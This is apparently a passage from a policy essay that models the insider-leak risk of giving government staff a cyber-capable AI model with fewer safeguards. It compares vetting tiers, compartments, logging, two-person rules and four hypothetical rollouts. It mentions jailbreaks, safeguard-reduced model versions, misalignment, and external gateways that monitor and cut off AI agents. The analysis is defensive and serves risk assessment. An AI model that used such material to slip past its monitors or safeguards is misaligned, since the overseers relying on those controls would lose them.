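The higher rate is eighty times the lower one, and this gap is the main uncertainty in the calculation. It is about as large as the ratio between 1.7 million users and 20,000, so giving the model to most of the Pentagon at the lower rate is about as risky as giving it to 20,000 people at the higher rate. People who agree on every fact about the rollout could still disagree about whether to go ahead because they believe different rates.

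The group of 300 looks fairly safe at either rate, with only a 0.6% chance of a leak over five years at the higher one. For 20,000 people, the five-year chance at the higher rate is 33%. For 1.7 million people, it is 35% even at the lower rate, though a model may not stay worth stealing for that long.

The 99.9% figure also depends on the exact formula used. Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ as the yearly rate of a random process, which limits the process to an average of at most one leak a year. His version gives 63% for 1.7 million users but nearly matches the table for the smaller groups.

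An agency could not settle the argument about p by running a pilot. If 20,000 people used the model for a year, the chance of no leak would be about 92% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one, so a year without a leak would be hardly any evidence for either. The pilot would have to run for about 38 years without a leak to favour the lower rate by twenty to one. One year without a leak among 1.7 million users would be much stronger evidence, but by then the agency would already have taken the risk. The agency would also need some confidence that it would have noticed a leak.

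### Where the assumptions fail

People differ in how likely they are to leak. For a fixed group this barely changes the result, which depends almost entirely on the average p. It matters more when the group grows, because the average can change. The first 300 users usually get accounts because someone chose them individually, and the next million because they work for the department, so the average p may rise with N. It could also fall, since the first users are often the technical specialists who would know best how to take something.

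Leaks are also not independent. One flaw in a login system can expose thousands of accounts, and colleagues share passwords. At the higher rate, 1.7 million users would produce an average of 6.8 leaks a year. If leaks came in batches of ten, the average would stay the same, but the chance of any leak in a given year would fall from 99.9% to 49%. Any year with a leak would then have at least ten, so a lower chance of a leak doesn't necessarily mean less danger.

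Another problem is that Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* describes the leak process as "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak next month does not depend on what has happened so far. But a person's p can change quickly, as the Vault 7 leaker's seems to have done after his dispute at work. A manager who knows about a dispute, a large debt or an approaching dismissal has information that a yearly average leaves out.

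Monitoring can lower p. As long as N × p is small, halving p reduces the chance of a leak as much as halving the number of users, N. But to bring the risk from 1.7 million users down to the risk from 20,000 through monitoring alone, an agency would have to cut p by a factor of 85.

The government's main programme for monitoring its staff is continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. GAO explains that automated checks of government and public records raise alerts about, for example, criminal activity, which prompt an investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the programme covered 78% of everyone due for enrolment, but only 54% of people in public trust positions. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly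 because improvements to continuous vetting were late. In the same quarter, the backlog of investigations into these alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000.

It is hard to tell how much this programme has lowered p. GAO found that more than 60% of the vetting data it reviewed at seven agencies were unreliable, although it was examining measures such as processing times, not the number of leaks. Record checks also miss some warning signs. Teixeira's colleagues saw him reading intelligence he did not need, which a search for arrests or debts would not reveal.

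Software that monitors use of the model could detect that kind of behaviour. It might deter some people and stop others before they had taken much. It would also uncover leaks that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so an agency's known leak rate might rise once it started monitoring properly, and managers would have to avoid treating that rise as a failure.

### Separate calculations for each role

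In the formula, a lent password and a stolen file of weights each count as one leak. A better method is to calculate the chance of a leak separately for each thing that could get out, counting only the people who could let it out.

Suppose a rollout has 1.7 million ordinary users, 2,000 administrators who can read the logs, and 200 engineers at the host who can reach the weights. These numbers are illustrative, as is the following assumption about p. If one cleared person in twenty had a technical job like those of Snowden, Teixeira and the Vault 7 leaker, and all bulk leakers came from that group, the group's p would be twenty times the average. Three people are far too few to establish this, but it seems reasonable to assume that technical staff with wide access are more likely than others to leak in bulk, so the table multiplies both rates by twenty for administrators and engineers.

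| What gets out | Who could take it | Number of people | Yearly chance, higher rate | Yearly chance, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The host's engineers | 200 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| The archive of logs | Administrators and the host's engineers | 2,200 | 16% | 0.2% |
| A large collection of one user's outputs | Ordinary users | 1,700,000 | 99.9% | 8.1% |

Adding a second host with its own 200 engineers would roughly double the chance of losing the weights, while adding another million ordinary users would leave it unchanged. At the higher rate, cutting the number of administrators from 2,000 to 200 would lower the chance of losing the archive from 16% to about 3%, and most users would not notice. These comparisons hold at both rates, so an agency can act on them without knowing p.

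The harm from each kind of leak matters as well as its chance of happening. Losing the weights is the least likely of the three but could easily be the most harmful. One user's outputs may be nearly worthless or may include a working attack program, depending on what the agency let that user do.

Lost and lent passwords need a separate rate, since neither estimate of p covers them. If one user in a thousand lost control of a login each year, even 300 users would have a 26% chance of at least one such loss a year, and 1.7 million users would have about 1,700 losses.

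A more useful figure would be the number of those logins that still work for an outsider at any given time. If each one kept working for three weeks, as one stolen Anthropic key did, about 98 would work on an average day. That number would fall to about five if the agency shut off each login within a day.

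## Ways to limit access inside government, and four rollouts compared

Shutting off lost logins quickly helps, but an agency can do more by deciding in advance who needs the model. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar decisions in 2026, when they let outside security specialists use models with fewer safeguards, and their rules show how such limits work in practice.

### Access by named task

An agency can give the model to a team for a stated task, such as searching the payroll system's code for security holes, and close the accounts when the task ends. No one else in the department then has a login that could be compromised. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide to its scheme as of October 2026, describes three tiers that work roughly this way.

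| Tier | Main work it allows | Most users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, and writing tools for them | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

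In the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. Account administrators count towards the user limit. If the organisation exceeds that limit, everyone loses the extra access until it is back within it. A government team that tests defences must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

Defense Access is much looser. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply for it, and it includes Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that Anthropic gave to about 50 partners in April. The limits in the upper tiers apply to each organisation separately, so forty offices of one department could have 3,000 Red Team users between them if Anthropic approved their applications.

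Task-based access doesn't stop someone from misusing the model while doing the task. For example, an analyst whose job is to find flaws can sell the ones they find. Vetting can also fail. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process for Daybreak Blue and removed access from the affected individuals, but didn't say how many there were. Anthropic asks applicants to "attest" that they have controls such as background checks, so it partly relies on their word.

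Vetting delays access and wrongly refuses some applicants, and OpenAI allows no retries or appeals after a failed verification. But a two-week review would have been short compared with the two months CISA waited for Mythos Preview. Unclear instructions from the White House may have delayed agencies more than careful vetting would have.

An agency can also give people the model's results without giving them accounts. Security firms in OpenAI's partner programme use Daybreak for their clients but keep access to the model themselves, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Anthropic similarly requires that clients of managed services get only finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed. The proposal for CISA to scan other agencies' networks would work the same way.

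### Modified versions

Most officials don't need a model that can write attack programs, so an agency can give them a version that won't. Fable 5 sends questions on topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*.

Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the user gets only certain outputs, such as the flaw or the patch, and the model rejects requests to carry out an attack.

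OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that a developer can divide these functions finely. OpenAI asked for help with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The default version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack program. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, ran the attack and broke into a test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so other users were limited more by permission than by the model's ability.

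Blocking some of the model's functions has almost no effect on an official who drafts documents. It hinders security staff more, because even approved users in Anthropic's programme may have legitimate requests refused. A determined user may also find a jailbreak, and the blocks don't protect the weights. A product that only finds flaws and writes patches still produces a list of flaws, which a thief may want.

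### Compartments

Compartments separate each team's work, so a stolen login exposes only part of it. Anthropic requires its API customers to put the advanced cyber functions in a separate workspace, and OpenAI requires an administrator to switch Daybreak on for each project and then for each model. The CIA's better-protected folder of finished hacking tools apparently wasn't stolen in the Vault 7 theft, which suggests even one well-protected compartment can help.

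People who can enter every compartment, usually administrators, remain a risk. Compartments also make the work less efficient. Two teams may spend weeks finding the same flaw, or each may find a minor flaw without anyone noticing that the two together let an attacker in.

Many agencies may not be ready to build compartments. In November 2026 GAO reported on agencies' plans for "zero trust", which means that systems check every request, even from inside the network. GAO found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed selected planning guidance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Some had not completely identified the users and assets on their networks. A CISA official said that 90% of the largest agencies had begun adopting zero trust. Both can be true, because an agency can install the tools before it knows everything they have to protect.

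Agencies also need to compartmentalize what AI agents can access. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) that he would not give an agent his own privileges. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended a gateway outside the model that monitors its inputs and outputs and can cut off the agent's access. Because the gateway is separate, it would still work if the model failed to follow its instructions.

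### Administrators and outgoing data

An agency can require two people to approve an administrator's riskiest actions, such as copying a backup or exporting the logs. This stops one angry or greedy person from acting alone. Ordinary users never notice the rule, so it hardly affects adoption, but every night shift needs a second qualified person. The rule fails if the two people collude or if the second approves everything without looking. It also doesn't stop an intruder who exploits a software flaw to bypass the approval step.

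The NSA's experience shows that a two-person rule is hard to put into practice. After the Snowden leak, the agency planned to require two people for access to its data centres and machine rooms. In 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that it had only partly done so. According to Sophos, the NSA's own inspector general found the rule still not properly in place in March 2018, almost five years after the leak.

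A limit on outgoing data protects the weights less as the rollout grows, because the limit has to rise with the number of users. With the earlier figures of 1 terabyte for the weights and 100 kilobytes a day for each user, a thief using the combined allowance of all users would take about 91 years to copy the weights with 300 users, 500 days with 20,000, and six days with 1.7 million. The limit also doesn't stop someone from sending out a short list of flaws or carrying data out on a portable drive, and a tight one hinders staff who need large outputs, such as programmers.

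### Logs and unused accounts

In 2012 the White House issued minimum standards for insider-threat programmes, which required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks. Ten years later, nobody was monitoring what Jack Teixeira's unit printed. A log can reveal a user who makes thousands of scripted requests or asks about subjects far from their job, but only if somebody reviews it.

Anthropic makes human review a condition of its programme. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic normally withholds the advanced cyber functions there, except from organisations it has exempted from data retention. An agency that handles secrets may well want that exemption, and would then have to review the flags itself.

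A large rollout needs many reviewers. Suppose each user makes ten requests a day, software flags one request in a thousand, and a reviewer can properly check 100 flags a day. Three hundred users would produce three flags a day, and 20,000 users would produce enough to keep two reviewers busy. A rollout to 1.7 million users would produce 17,000 flags a day and require 170 reviewers, who would also need to understand the users' work.

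Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, insisted that a person must always be involved. They would have much less to disagree about if reviewers had only three flags a day to check. Even good reviewers will miss someone who asks ordinary questions slowly or photographs the screen.

Closing unused accounts is the cheapest measure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes disabling accounts left unused for a set period. Someone who returns from long leave has to ask for access again. This removes forgotten logins but misses an account that an outsider uses every day.

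Anthropic's programme requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week unless the thief also gets its replacement. The lowest tier will stop accepting API keys on 15 December 2026.

An agency has to keep removing access, because access lists grow again after a clear-out. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA's list of people allowed to move data on removable media grew again after a clear-out in 2014, as its list of privileged users had.

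### Four hypothetical rollouts

Suppose a government gives the version with fewer safeguards to one of these groups:

- (a) 300 vetted analysts, who send queries on a closed network
- (b) 20,000 staff and contractors in several agencies, who use commercial government clouds
- (c) 1.7 million users across one department
- (d) 2,000 users of a classified data centre that a contractor runs, where the weights are installed and 60 administrators can reach them

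The table uses the previous section's higher and lower estimates of how often people leak. The chances for (a) to (c) cover leaks by users.

| | (a) Analysts | (b) Several agencies | (c) Whole department | (d) Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | People an official has chosen individually | People chosen by many agencies and contractors | Anyone who works there | 2,000 users, plus administrators the contractor hired |
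| What can they do with it? | Their named task, if the version matches it | Varies with each agency's settings and tools | The same for everyone, unless the department builds separate versions | Administrators can remove any safeguard |
| Can the holder see the use? | Yes, with one part-time reviewer | Partly; several clouds and contractors keep the logs | Only with a large review staff | Only through the contractor, whose administrators may control the logs |
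| Can the holder withdraw access? | Within hours | Within hours, though tools built on the model would stop working | In theory, but much daily work would depend on it | Yes for users; no for a copied file |
| Can users pass it on? | Mainly outputs | Outputs, logins and keys | Outputs and logins on a very large scale | Users, mainly outputs; administrators, the whole model |
| Yearly chance of a leak, higher estimate | 0.12% | 7.7% | 99.9% | 0.8% by users; 0.5% for the weights |
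| Yearly chance of a leak, lower estimate | 0.0015% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 0.01% by users; 0.006% for the weights |

Rollout (b) is closest to existing practice, such as agencies' use of GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise. It is also hardest to judge, because one agency may choose its users carefully while another enrols a contractor's whole staff.

The table assumes that the host in (a) to (c) already holds the weights, so the rollout adds no new copy. This may be wrong for the analysts, because a network cut off from the internet needs its own copy of the model. If the government installs one just for them, it takes on much of the risk of the data centre to serve 300 users.

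The data centre looks fairly safe if one counts only its users, but its administrators could leak the weights. If technical staff with wide access are twenty times as likely to leak as the average person, as assumed in the last section, users in the whole-department rollout would leak outputs about 1,400 times as often as the data centre's administrators would leak the weights. The ratio is the same for both estimates. The data centre would therefore do more harm on average than the whole-department rollout only if losing the weights did more than about 1,400 times as much damage as a typical user's leak. For the data centre to do more harm than rollout (b), losing the weights would need to do only about 17 times as much damage.

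Both seem plausible. Most officials' saved answers are worth very little to a thief, while anyone with the weights can run the whole model for years, without safeguards or logs. The comparison with the whole department is less certain if many of its users can produce attack programs, because one leaked program, EternalBlue, contributed to billions of dollars of damage. But the calculation covers only insiders. A new copy of the weights also gives foreign hackers another target, and the contractor may guard it less well than the developer does.

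The government could make the data centre much safer without turning away any users. At the higher estimate, cutting the number of administrators from 60 to 10 would lower the yearly chance of losing the weights from 0.5% to 0.08%. Two-person approval and machines that resist copying would reduce it further.

### Whether a rollout should pass the tests for a public release

Critics of wide government use argue that when a developer withholds a model, hospitals, small software makers and independent researchers may go without a tool that could protect them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber capabilities. If the government then gives the model to 1.7 million people, much of the safety gained by withholding it is lost, but the public still can't use it. The critics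 conclude that such a rollout should pass the same tests as a public release, which are designed on the assumption that some users are hostile.

If the version passes, there is little reason to keep it from the public. If it fails, a department with 1.7 million employees has to explain why working there makes it safe to give them access.

Supporters of government use reply that a version could be safe enough for the department and still too dangerous to release to everyone. The department knows its users' names, can log what they do and can close their accounts. Someone who leaks can go to prison, as Teixeira did. A vetted workforce should also have a smaller share of hostile people than the public.

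They also argue that defenders need the model early. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says these capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. If so, defenders have little time to find flaws before attackers have similar models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA wanted to see every model as it took a leading role in the government's voluntary testing programme. When parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both attack and defence.

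There is some evidence that early access helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two European Union cyber bodies reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, which the company then fixed. The patches are real, although OpenAI chose these examples and sells the models. Specialists at cyber agencies did the work, so the evidence supports giving the model to teams like the 300 analysts much more than to a whole department.

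The critics' best reply is that the safeguards have to exist in practice. The threat of prison did not stop Teixeira or the Vault 7 leaker, and a handful of reviewers cannot supervise users through a log of 17 million requests a day. The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos* cites a person familiar with officials' thinking who said that giving a hacker Mythos would be like turning a conventional soldier into a special forces operator. A department-wide rollout would offer that capability to people whose jobs don't require it. OpenAI also acknowledged, in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from "misuse or misalignment". Criminal penalties do not address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its users did not intend.

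The supporters' best reply is that the public benefits from patched software without an account, so excluding people from the model does less harm than the critics suggest. Developers are also giving more defenders access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Making a small defence team wait for the tests used for a public release would also give attackers more time and improve safety very little.

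The supporters are right about the analysts, and about the security teams within the 20,000 if each agency chooses and monitors its teams properly. For the whole department, and for any agency in (b) that lets contractors enrol whomever they like, the critics are right. A department could address most of both sides' concerns by giving everyone a version that would pass the tests for a public release and limiting the version with fewer safeguards to specialist teams.

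Neither argument fits the data centre well. Its 2,000 users may be vetted and logged as carefully as the analysts, but that gives little protection against an administrator who copies the weights or a foreign state that breaks in. Imprisoning the administrator wouldn't get the file back. For this rollout, the government should assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights, and test the building, the machines and the 60 administrators against that threat.
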